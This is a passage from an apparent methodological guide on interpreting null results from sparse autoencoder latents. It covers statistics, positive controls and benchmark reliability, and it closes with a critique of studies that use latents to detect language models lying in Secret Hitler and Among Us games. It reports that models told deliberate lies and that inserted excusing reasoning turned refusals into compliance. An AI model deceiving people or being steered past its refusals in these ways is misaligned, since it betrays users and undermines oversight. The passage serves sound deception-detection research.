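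This distorts a count more when the texts are less varied. If a general latent for dishonesty doesn't activate on insurance fraud because a more specific latent does, a study with many kinds of dishonesty would lose a few hits, while a study of insurance fraud alone would get none. Testing the general latent on other kinds of dishonesty would reveal the problem.

Researchers are still developing training methods to prevent absorption and splitting. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalise latents that have similar directions when they fire together, and report less of both problems with no loss in reconstruction quality.

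### When an adjective silences a noun's latents

Absorption doesn't explain every case in which an expected latent fails to fire. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared the latents that fire on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If a code were just a list of properties, the adjective would add latents and remove none. In 200 series of such sentences, with up to five adjectives each, adding an adjective typically removed 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun.

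Around the middle of Gemma 3 270M, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. This figure is approximate because the test applied the later layer's SAE to earlier layers, on which it was not trained. At the layer where they were lost, about 80% of these previously active latents had values near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. The pattern was similar in Matryoshka SAEs, whose design reduces absorption.

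Some of these losses may be correct. For example, a latent that responds to a noun directly after "a" should stop firing when an adjective comes between them. But a researcher who picks latents by running a bare word through the model may choose many that stop firing in a real sentence, so researchers should pick latents using texts like those in the study.

### Latents with the wrong label

If a few latents separate the texts well but those with matching labels do not activate, the labels are probably at fault. A label such as "deception" may come from texts that discuss deception, while the study's texts are themselves deceptive. Tian and colleagues found in early trials that adding a latent's description to their text-writing prompt made the new texts less likely to activate that latent, apparently because many descriptions were too general. Ranking latents by how well they separate labelled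 texts avoids relying on descriptions, but it requires the multiple-testing corrections described in the previous section.

### Loss at the TopK cutoff

A TopK SAE can also set a latent to zero because others narrowly outrank it. If k is 2 and the three highest values are 4.5, 1.5 and 1.4, the third latent is set to zero. A small change in wording that keeps the meaning the same can swap the second and third values, so that the third latent is kept and the second is set to zero.

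Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often this kind of change happens. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that, if it fires on a text, it also fires on a paraphrase of that text:

Sᵢ = P(latent i fires on x′ | latent i fires on x)

Here x′ is a paraphrase of x. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and people checked that they kept the meaning. The SAEs were for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and the study trained three with each combination of 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 latents and a k of 32, 64 or 128. These are the averages for rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens:

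| k | Sensitivity of rare latents | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

The number of latents made almost no difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would have meant picking the one with the least stable rare latents.

Huang and colleagues explain the result by the margin, which is how far a latent's value lies above the cutoff. Values further down the ranking are closer together, so a larger k puts the cutoff where small changes alter the order. They sorted selected latents into eight groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94% were no longer selected on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest from it.

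Their repair adds a term to the training loss. For each latent that fires on a text, the term penalises the SAE unless the latent's value on the paraphrase is clearly above the values of the latents just below the paraphrase's cutoff. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and there was none in Gemma 2 9B.

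Much of that gain seems to come from the latents firing more often in general. In a separate comparison, the repair raised the rate at which rare latents fired again on the correct paraphrase from 0.690 to 0.755, but it also raised the rate on paraphrases of unrelated texts from 0.452 to 0.507. The gap between the two rates, which matters for detecting a concept, grew by only about 0.01.

The experiment also measured sensitivity on inputs unlike any in the training data, which may affect all its results. Huang and colleagues trained the SAEs on single tokens but tested them on the average vector of up to 64 tokens. They report that the value at the cutoff was often negative at larger k, whereas Gao and colleagues almost never saw this in ordinary use. When the cutoff is negative, every latent with a positive value is already active, so a latent that becomes inactive has dropped below zero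 rather than been displaced by other latents.

Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, with sensitivity rising with L0 and falling with dictionary size. They encoded tokens one at a time and did not restrict their averages to rare latents. The definition of "rare" may explain some of the disagreement. In a dictionary of 12,288 latents, average density is 0.26% at a k of 32 and 1.04% at a k of 128, so many latents that are too rare to count at the lower k are included at the higher one. The study therefore compares different kinds of latents at low and high k, and it would be premature to prefer a small k based on this study.

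The margin is useful whichever pattern turns out to be general. Huang and colleagues found a similar trend in a Gemma Scope SAE with fixed thresholds, where 62% of the active latents nearest their thresholds became inactive on a paraphrase, compared with 1.5% of those furthest above. So after a zero result, the researcher should look at the latent's values before the rule sets them to zero. If they are just below the cutoff on texts with the concept and far below it on others, the latent responds to the concept, and an AUROC calculated from those values will measure how well it separates the two groups of texts.

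### Close matches that never fire

A researcher can also search without labels by finding the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to a probe's, but this latent may be silent too. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a small artificial model that represented 22 known features well in eight dimensions, then trained a TopK SAE with 128 latents and a k of 4. Each feature had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Yet two of these latents, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired on 500 samples that contained the matching feature.

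The two latents had zero hits because Bal ignored the sign of the similarity. The model had placed some features in opposite directions, and these latents pointed the opposite way from the features they supposedly matched. Each fired on every sample of the opposite feature. With the sign included, the similarities are about −1, and a latent that can't have a negative activation would not be expected to fire on the matched feature.

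Bal kept only the closest latent for each feature, so the audit would have missed a second latent that pointed the right way but had a slightly lower similarity. It therefore doesn't show that the dictionary had lost either feature. The audit's results are a reason to keep the sign when searching by direction, and to check that a latent fires on a few texts with the concept before using it.

Bal's abstract misleadingly reports that up to 77% of well-matched features had latents that never fired. The figure comes from a worse SAE in which 17 of the 22 closest latents never fired, but most of the 22 had similarities below 0.90. In a later run of the same setup, 3 of the 18 latents with similarities above 0.90 never fired. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those seven latents never fired, but the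 sample is too small to estimate a general rate.

A match can also fail when the sign is correct. The decoder may have the right direction while the encoder responds to something narrower than the concept, as in absorption.

### When removing a latent changes nothing

Researchers often ablate a latent to test whether it matters, usually by subtracting its contribution from the activation. An effect of zero may be as uninformative as a hit rate of zero. Ablating a silent latent subtracts nothing, so the first check is whether the latent was active. Ablating Bal's two silent latents had exactly no effect, but when Bal forced one of them on with a negative sign, the output for the matching feature changed 310 times as much as the average output for other features.

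The information may also have moved to another token position. In the first-letter task, ablation at the word's position had little effect after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention had already copied the letter to the position where the model would answer. A zero from this test shows only that the model's output no longer depends on the information at the ablated position.

A less obvious choice is which of the latent's activating tokens to test. Most researchers ablate at the token where the latent fires most strongly, but Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the dictionary. Noël matched similar latents across six Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The matched latents fired most strongly on the same token in only 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries.

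To see how much this affects ablation results, Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights with small differences in method, so that latents with the same number were comparable across all six. When each SAE used its own strongest tokens, differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in effects on Gemma 2 2B and 11.9% on Gemma 3 1B. When all six used the same tokens, this fell to 0% and 2.4%. Another reasonable way of choosing the shared tokens left 6.3% on Gemma 3 1B, so the correction for that model is less complete than it first appears.

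Noël also found that differences between tokens for the same latent in the same SAE accounted for 67% of the variance, which matters more than the other figures for interpreting a single zero. A latent can have a large effect at one token and almost none at another. If removing it matters at 10 of the 100 tokens where it fires, testing one random token will miss the effect 90% of the time, and testing six will miss it about 53% of the time.

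Activation strength does not reliably predict which tokens matter. Together with the token's position and its rank among the latent's tokens, it explained only 0.5% of this variation. Noël measured at most six tokens per latent, chosen because the latent fired strongly on them, so activation strength might predict more across its full range.

Ablation also removes a longer vector for some latents than for others. The median length removed was 3.6 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.8 for the most frequent tenth, so a rare latent can seem unimportant partly because the intervention was small. In one comparison, the trained dictionary's rarest latents had smaller effects than the random dictionary's, but larger effects once Noël divided the effects by the length of the vector removed.

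A more reliable test ablates the latent at many of the tokens where it fires, excluding start tokens, and reports the range of effects and the length of the vector removed. It should also measure the effect on predictions several tokens later, since attention may carry the information forward before the model uses it.

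## How much a zero supports

After any zero, whether from a hit count or an ablation, it is sensible to assume the tool is broken until it passes a positive control, which is an input on which a working tool must give a hit. Running one usually takes minutes. Without it, a researcher cannot tell whether the tool can never give a hit or the model does not represent the concept.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a failed control for a test of whether refusal is separate from moral content in OLMo 3 7B Instruct. The test measured how much of a direction's length lies within the subspace spanned by three directions for moral content. Known moral directions that were held out from the subspace scored only 0.40 to 0.47. Activations at the token tested vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, so a typical random direction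 scores about √(3/15), or 0.45. Since the held-out moral directions scored no higher than random ones, a low score for the refusal direction would have been no evidence that refusal is separate from moral content.

### Four kinds of positive control

| Control | A pass shows that | It does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that plainly contain the concept | The whole chain works on obvious cases | Subtle cases, or texts in another style |
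| The latent's own top examples | This latent works in this harness | Whether its label is right, or whether it fires on texts like the study's |
| A direction added to the activations at known strength | The SAE and the counting code respond to that direction at that strength | Whether the model uses that direction for the concept |
| Another latent known to fire | The harness can load, encode and count | The latents that the study relies on |

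Plain texts are the most useful because they test every link at once. They should match the study's texts in length, format and how they contain the concept. For a study of sarcastic replies, the controls should be sarcastic replies, not essays about sarcasm. The researcher also needs matching texts without the concept, because a latent that fires on everything passes any positive control. If the latent doesn't fire on the plain texts, the three probes from the previous section can show where the concept was lost.

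Many latents do not fire on shortened versions of their own top examples, so these examples need to include the preceding text. A harder control uses newly written imitations, as in the sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues. They requested all ten texts for a latent at once, because separate requests produced less varied texts.

A different latent is the weakest control, especially if it fires strongly. In the toy example, latent 4 still fired strongly with every activation halved. A latent that is normally just above its threshold is a better choice than one that fires strongly.

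### Adding a direction at known strength

The researcher can also take activations from texts without the concept, add a direction that represents it, and encode the result. Repeating this at several strengths gives a detection limit, the strength above which the latent fires. In the toy SAE, latent 3 fires when the third coordinate exceeds 1.5. Adding (0, 0, 1) to token D gives no hit at a strength of 1 but gives one at 2. If the harness halves the activations after the addition, the limit rises from 1.5 to 3, and the control at 2 no longer gives a hit, which reveals the fault.

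The strength should match what the model produces on real texts. A reasonable choice is the average difference between texts with and without the concept, measured along the direction. At ten times that strength, a latent may fire even if it would not fire on any natural example.

Encoding the direction by itself doesn't work. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a direction for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The most active latent had an activation of 95.0 for this direction and 89.1 for a vector of zeros. The next most active had 36.3 and 35.9. The code therefore reflected the encoder's biases, not the direction. Those biases offset components that ordinary activations always contain. Subtracting one set of activations from another to obtain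 the direction removed these components, and making the direction longer does not restore them.

A direction can also work partly by reducing activations. Of the latents that fired on either set of prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the prompts without the corrigible answer. An SAE gives such latents an activation of zero when it encodes the direction alone. A real activation contains the usual components, so adding the direction to it can weaken latents that were already active.

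*SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes software for finding patterns in DNA sequences, applies the same principle. It simulates labels from five known features and treats an empty result as informative only if the software recovers a planted effect of comparable size. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports a test that could not meet this standard. One arm of its audit could only detect changes of at least 0.081 in an overlap score, but the fine-tuning used as the positive control changed the score by 0.025. A zero from that arm would therefore not rule out an effect as large as that of the fine-tuning.

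### The upper limit on how common the concept is

Veterinary researchers face a similar problem when they want to declare a country free of an infection after testing some of its animals with an imperfect test. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that absolute proof is impossible. Researchers usually choose a low prevalence and calculate the probability that every test would be negative if the infection were at least that common.

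For an SAE, suppose a fraction f of texts contain the concept and the tool gives a hit on a fraction s of those. As in the formula in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection*, each text then has a probability fs of giving a true hit. With n independent texts, the chance of no hits is at most

(1 − fs)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when fs is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

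f < 3 / (ns)

With 300 texts and no hits, the limit depends on the sensitivity:

| Sensitivity s | Upper limit on the concept's frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100%, which is no limit |

The same formula gives the number of texts a study needs. To support the claim that a concept appears in at most 1% of texts, a zero result must come from at least 600 texts if the sensitivity is 0.5, and at least 3,000 if it is 0.1.

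Related texts count for less. Suppose a language model wrote the 300 texts from 30 prompts, ten from each. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a correction for animals from the same herd, called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

b is the number of animals from each herd, or texts from each prompt, and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how similar members of a group are. With b = 10 and ρ = 0.2, D is 2.8. The 300 texts then count as about 107 independent ones, and the limit at full sensitivity rises from 1% to 2.8%. If texts from the same prompt always gave the same result, the 300 texts would count as 30, and the limit would be 10%.

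### Estimating the sensitivity

If the tool gives a hit on 18 of 20 control texts, the estimate of s is 0.9 and the limit for 300 study texts is 1.1%. With only 20 controls, the 95% lower confidence bound on s is 0.72, and using that value raises the limit to 1.4%.

If the tool gives no hits on the 20, s may be as high as 14%, but it may also be zero. The 300 zeros then place no limit on the concept's frequency, and adding more study texts cannot help. The researcher has to find the fault or use another tool.

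Reblitz-Richardson describes a case where a zero came from an intervention that was too weak. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused seven harmful requests, and inserting reasoning that excused each request did not change any of the refusals. Zero in seven is compatible with a true rate of up to 35% (the approximation 3/n gives 43%, which is too high for so few trials), although it looked as if the model could not reverse a decision to refuse. Stronger insertions later turned six of ten refusals into compliance. If the original insertions had been equally effective, the chance of seven failures in a row would have been less than 0.2%, so the small sample was probably not the main problem.

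Controls also tend to be easier than the study's texts. Suppose that half of the concept's occurrences are plain and detected with a sensitivity of 0.9, and half are subtle and detected with a sensitivity of 0.1. The average sensitivity is 0.5, so the limit is 2%, not the 1.1% calculated from plain controls alone. The study needs subtle controls if the subtle cases matter most.

A strict definition of a hit lowers the sensitivity further. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) lists the units that are active on every training example of a concept, and notes that the SAE may still have information about the concept when this list is empty. Even a latent with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a 12% chance of firing on every one of 20 examples.

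Ablation tests also have a sensitivity. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested latents that fire mostly before a particular next token, in two layers each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. Removing a latent counted as a success if it harmed predictions of that token more than other predictions. The test succeeded for 45% of 405 latents, compared with 0.5% of similarly active latents associated with other tokens.

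To measure how often the test misses real effects, the study also removed directions that, according to the gradient, should influence the token. In Pythia 410M, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so the control was invalid and the failures there are hard to interpret. In Pythia 160M, the test detected an effect for 90% of the control directions and 40% of the latents, which suggests that about 44% of those latents (0.40/0.90) have the effect. The true share may be higher, because the gradient selects unusually influential directions and the test probably misses weaker effects more often.

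Another test activated latents where they are normally inactive. Across all four set-ups, 70% of latents passed at least one of the two tests. About a quarter had therefore failed ablation but passed the other test, so a zero from ablation alone would have been misleading for them.

### How likely it is that the tool is broken

The upper limit assumes that the tool works as well on the study's texts as on the controls. If no control has been run, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the tool is broken after a zero result. Suppose this chance was 20% before the study, a broken tool always gives a zero, and a working tool misses the concept 10% of the time when it is present. Tian and colleagues found an average miss rate close to 10% for latents in large dictionaries.

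If the concept was as likely to be present as absent, the ways to get a zero are:

- The tool is broken: 0.2
- The tool works and the concept is absent: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- The tool works but misses the concept: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04

These probabilities add up to 0.64, so the chance that the tool is broken is 0.2/0.64, or about 31%. If the concept were 95% likely to be present, the last two probabilities would be 0.04 and 0.076, the total would be 0.316, and the chance that the tool is broken would be about 63%.

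| | Presence was 50% likely | Presence was 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Tool broken, after the zero | 31% | 63% |
| Concept absent, after the zero | 78% | 16% |
| Tool broken, after a passed control | 0% | 0% |
| Concept absent, after a passed control | 91% | 34% |

The rule that a zero means a broken tool is therefore too strong as a guide to what to believe when the concept was as likely to be absent as present. In that case, the tool probably works and the concept is probably absent. The rule is about right when the researcher had good reason to expect the concept. The control is worth running in both cases because it takes so little effort.

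A zero result does not always make absence likely, even when the tool has passed its control. If the concept was 95% likely to be present before the test and the tool has a 10% miss rate, the most likely explanation for a zero is that a working tool missed the concept. Reducing the miss rate to 1%, for example by testing more texts, would raise the chance of absence after a zero from 34% to 84%.

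The zeros in the table are also correct only if a broken tool never passes the control. A tool with a fault that silences only faint latents may still pass an easy control. Suppose a broken tool passes half the time and a working tool always passes. After a zero result and a passed control, the chance that the tool is broken is still 19% for the coin-flip concept and 46% for the expected one.

### When a comparison finds no difference

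A finding of "no difference" between two SAEs is another kind of zero, and it also depends on what the test could have detected. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs. Two of its scores need some explanation:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe for one attribute, such as profession, that has also learned to rely on another, such as gender. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the resulting error disappears.
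- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession, and measures how much more this harms that probe than the probes for other professions.

Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. This threshold is 3.93 times the standard deviation across the five runs. The multiplier is larger than the usual 2 because both runs are noisy and five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

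| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 tasks | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Predicting activations from descriptions | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 tasks | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On the last score, an SAE would have to do almost twice as well as this one for a single run to show the difference. Even if the true difference equalled the threshold, a comparison would miss it about half the time.

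To claim that two SAEs are equally good, a researcher should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Stevenson describes this threshold, called the equivalence margin, for clinical trials. Suppose the margin is 0.02 and the measured difference between two SAEs is 0.003 on each of two scores. On the 113-task probing score, the true difference probably lies between −0.005 and 0.011, which is inside the margin, so the SAEs are equivalent on that score. On the one-latent score, the true difference could lie anywhere from −0.032 to 0.038, so the comparison doesn't support claiming either that the SAEs are equivalent or that they differ.

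Training adds more noise. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different variant scored best in each set of training runs.

### Scores that reward the wrong SAE

More runs reduce noise but don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Chanin also tracked four SAEs while they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP fell during training for all four. SCR fell for two of them even at its standard setting of 10 latents.

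Chanin takes the declines to imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The trend lines don't fully support this, because they leave out the first 100 million tokens. A falling score is also not necessarily a bad one. Training rewards reconstruction, and on artificial data Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw an SAE move away from the correct directions when its L0 was too low.

The stronger evidence comes from SAEs of known quality. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, Chanin built an oracle SAE that contains the first 4,096 features exactly and always activates them correctly. SCR at its standard setting ranked this oracle below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, trained SAEs whose directions were closer to the true ones tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64).

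Probing did better, but its accuracy saturated too early. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features that the SAEs had room to learn was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A tie at 99% therefore gives little evidence of which dictionary is closer to the true directions.

Chanin then damaged a real Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. One version kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. The other had random weights, with thresholds set to match the original's L0. RAVEL, shown in the last column, measures whether a researcher can edit one fact without changing others.

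| SAE | Probing, 113 tasks | Descriptions | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.745 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Probing and descriptions cannot detect the shuffled decoder because they use only the encoder. The same was true of the smaller probing test. Random weights also score far above zero on these tests, so an SAE with no learned features would score 0.75 on the probing test.

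SCR and RAVEL clearly detect both kinds of damage. Chanin says TPP does too, but the evidence is weak because TPP's drop of 0.042 is only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the intact SAE's score, with three runs of each. No single score passes every test here, so a claim that two SAEs do not differ should name the score and at least one kind of damage it can detect.

### Debugging only the unwelcome results

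A researcher who expects hits will look for a fault after a zero, and may stop looking once hits appear. Suppose the concept is absent, and each change to the harness, such as another layer, a lower threshold or a few more latents, has an independent 5% chance of producing hits by accident. The chance of a false success is about 40% after ten changes and 64% after twenty.

A new fault can also be mistaken for a repair. In the earlier example with normally distributed values, doubling the scale of the activations raised L0 from 22 to 1,095. At that level, almost any silent set of latents would begin to fire on a long enough text, and a researcher waiting for hits would have no reason to check further. Treating a zero as a sign of a broken tool encourages this error unless researchers check hits just as strictly.

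Reblitz-Richardson describes a published paper which reported that late layers of a model were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. Correcting for the size of the activations reduced the ratio to about 2. The problem went unnoticed through many checks in the researcher's working sessions and was caught only after publication, in a fresh re-reading. Reblitz-Richardson also admits that a list of caught errors cannot show how many others were missed.

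The best protection is to fix the controls before the study and debug only on them. The researcher writes down the control texts, the latents, the definition of a hit and a pass mark, then adjusts the harness without looking at the study's results. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, a tool with a sensitivity of 0.9 passes 96% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 passes less than 1%. After the tool passes, the researcher runs the study's texts only once. If a repair still seems necessary after that run, it should also work on other SAEs, as Bloom required of the bias correction in the GPT-2 small dispute before withdrawing it.

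Hits need as much checking as zeros, including against a null model and matched texts without the concept. In an early experiment, steering Llama 3.1 8B along a harmfulness direction reversed 23% of its decisions to comply or refuse. Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the steering with 20 random directions of the same length as a control. The harmfulness direction reversed none of the decisions, while some random directions reversed many. The 23% would have been easy to accept because it was the expected result.

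Debugging also needs a stopping point, such as the end of the eight-step acceptance test or a fixed number of attempts. If the controls pass and no step fails, the researcher should accept the zero. If the controls still fail, the researcher should report that the tool could not detect the concept, which is not a finding about the model. A calculation can sometimes justify stopping earlier. Reblitz-Richardson used saved data to show that no feasible number of texts would make one noisy measurement on Llama 3.1 8B conclusive, and cancelled the rerun.

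### What a reported zero should state

- The model, layer and SAE, and the results of the acceptance test.
- The latents, how the researcher chose them, and what counted as a hit.
- The number of texts, their source, and how many independent texts they are worth.
- The positive controls, when the researcher fixed them, and how many gave a hit.
- The hit rate on matched texts without the concept.
- The estimated sensitivity with its lower limit, and the kinds of text it applies to.
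- The resulting upper limit on the concept's frequency, or for an ablation or comparison, the smallest effect that the test could detect.
- Every configuration that the researcher tried, and which changes came after seeing the study's results.

For a study of sarcasm in customer emails, the main result might read: "None of the three latents fired on any of 300 independently sampled emails. At least one fired on 18 of 20 plainly sarcastic control emails and on none of 20 matched sincere ones. If sarcasm in the sampled emails is as plain as in the controls, it occurs in fewer than about 1.4% of such emails." The 1.4% combines two 95% confidence limits, so it holds with at least 90% confidence.

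## A worked case: deception latents that stayed silent

One published zero result came with few of these details. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) got language models to lie in a game and found that latents labelled for deception mostly stayed inactive. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's subtitle, which includes the words "Our Current Safety Tools Are Blind".

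### The game

The game is based on Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden team tries to get its leader elected. The prompt contains an invented record of earlier rounds. The model plays the secret leader of the Fascist team and must give a speech as a candidate for president. Two other players have just demanded to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. The rules forbid lying in speeches but state that nobody enforces this.

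All 38 models lied at least once, as did all six tested on a version with snails and slugs in place of the political parties. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and even a model that lies in only a tenth of games has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that most of these samples are too small for statistical inference, and that the instruction to play "ruthlessly to win" rules out any claim about spontaneous lying. But testing the latents requires only clear lies, and the models told them in this game. For example, one of Gemma 2's speeches began, "Let me be unequivocally clear: I am a Liberal."

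### The silent latents

DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the labels of Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 latents for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Four of the latents they name were inactive in most of the lies: 10248 (false information in the news), 1741 (political falsehoods), 6442 (manipulation and deception) and 14971 (betrayal and deception). Only 5665 (secrecy in interactions) fired reliably. They don't report how many transcripts they encoded or how often each latent fired, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the firing rates.

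| Link | What the study established | What the gap could explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the lie | Models made false claims about their role | Gemma may have been reading another model's lies |
| The representation is at the layer read | Nothing; the paper names no layer | The lie may be represented only at other layers |
| It has a form that a latent can capture | Nothing | No single latent could have fired |
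| The dictionary has a latent for it | Some labels mention deception | Those latents may detect talk about deception |
| That latent fires | The named latents were mostly silent | A more specific latent may have fired instead |
| The label leads to it | Nothing | The right latent may have an unrelated label |
| The harness counts it | Latent 5665 fired | The harness may have used the wrong dictionary, tokens or scale |

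### Which dictionary the numbers belong to

A latent's number identifies it only within one SAE. On Neuronpedia, the latent 5665 whose label matches the paper's is in the SAE for layer 17 of the base Gemma 2 2B model, and the matching latent 6442 is in the SAE for layer 16. The named latents therefore seem to come from at least two SAEs. If the harness loaded only one, at least one of the numbers referred to an unrelated latent.

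The appendix adds to the doubt by naming "GemmaScope-res-16k" for the first run and an "IT version", meaning one for a chat model, for later tests. Elsewhere the paper refers to "Gemma 2 8B", but Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope mainly for the 2B and 9B models. If DeLeeuw and colleagues looked up the base model's latent numbers in a chat model's dictionary, all five probably pointed to unrelated latents, most of which would be silent on a short speech whatever the model was doing.

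The appendix also lists latents 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged", although the main text calls them dormant. The phrase comes just after a description of the keyword search, so it may mean only that the search kept finding them.

Even in the right dictionary, latent 6442 is a doubtful detector of deception. Two other automatic labels on Neuronpedia describe it as responding to forms of the verb "to be". It fires on only 0.3% of tokens, far less often than that verb appears, so those labels must be incomplete too.

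### Which tokens the harness read

The full prompt has more than 2,000 words and discusses deception openly, for example in the law against it. A latent that responds to talk of deception should fire there whether or not the model goes on to lie, so the prompt contains a positive control. If the harness encoded the prompt and the four latents did not fire on those sentences, the harness or the labels are probably wrong. If it encoded only the speech, the latents had much less to respond to, because a player can falsely claim to be a Liberal without mentioning deception.

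The choice of tokens also affects the one hit, latent 5665, which fires on 0.456% of tokens in ordinary text. If its firings were independent, it would fire at least once in about half of all 150-token speeches, and almost certainly in a 3,000-token transcript. Its activity is not evidence that it detected the lie without a comparison to its hit rate on honest speeches from the same game.

The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, and in the full version of the game the lie comes well after that point. DeLeeuw and colleagues also wrote a shorter version to run on a small GPU alongside Gemma, which may have avoided this problem.

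### Who wrote the lies

DeLeeuw and colleagues don't say whether Gemma wrote the game transcripts that the harness encoded. They also tested the latents on reports by GPT-4, which had acted as a stock trader in an earlier study and concealed its insider trading. Gemma isn't deciding to lie when it reads such a report, so any representation of its own dishonesty might be absent.

Using another model's text makes the zero result harder to interpret, but it doesn't make detecting deception impossible. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained linear probes on the activations. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on these transcripts. It caught 57% of positive cases at a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, but only 19% at a 1% rate.

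### Steering that did not stop the lies

The steering experiments used a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and an SAE from Goodfire. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 latents by hand, many labelled for deception, on a scale from −1 (full suppression) to +1. Llama, playing the leader of the Slugs, kept claiming to be a Snail. It lied with the latent for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to −1 and also with it set to +1.

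The Llama result adds little to the result from Gemma. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that the Llama latents labelled for deception also seldom fired during the lies, and suppressing a latent that isn't firing changes nothing. They don't state how many times they ran each setting. If suppressing a latent cut the rate of lying from 100% to 50%, a single run would still produce a lie half the time.

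The appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie but left the text barely coherent. Raising a latent for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilt-laden admissions. Raising one for "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest. With so many settings tested, some of these may be accidents, but they are a reason to think some of the latents may affect lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that latents for lying may be so entangled with the model's ability to play that suppressing them breaks both.

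In their one positive control, the researchers adjusted a latent for bananas, and Llama stopped mentioning them. This showed that the steering tool could change the model's output. But lying in this game is a choice about what to claim, not a topic with its own vocabulary, as bananas are, so a closer control would be a latent already known to change a decision. The banana test also didn't check detection, since it used neither Gemma nor the code that counted Gemma's latents. Checking detection required texts on which the four silent latents should fire.

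A second analysis, of 149 insider-trading prompts, had more success using latents regardless of their labels. Their activations separated cases where Llama made the trade from cases where it refused. However, the latents that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". Making a trade and refusing one involve different words, so this separation may have nothing to do with honesty.

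### Latents that detect but do not steer

Another study found latents in Llama that did separate deceptive players from honest ones. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had models play a text version of the game of that name, in which two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without being caught. They first looked for Goodfire latents that distinguished answers to factual questions when the model was told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then tested ten of these on the game, without choosing them again:

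| Label | AUROC, impostor against crewmate |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Three other labels about deception | 0.526 to 0.675 |
| Four other labels about honesty or giving information | 0.500 each |
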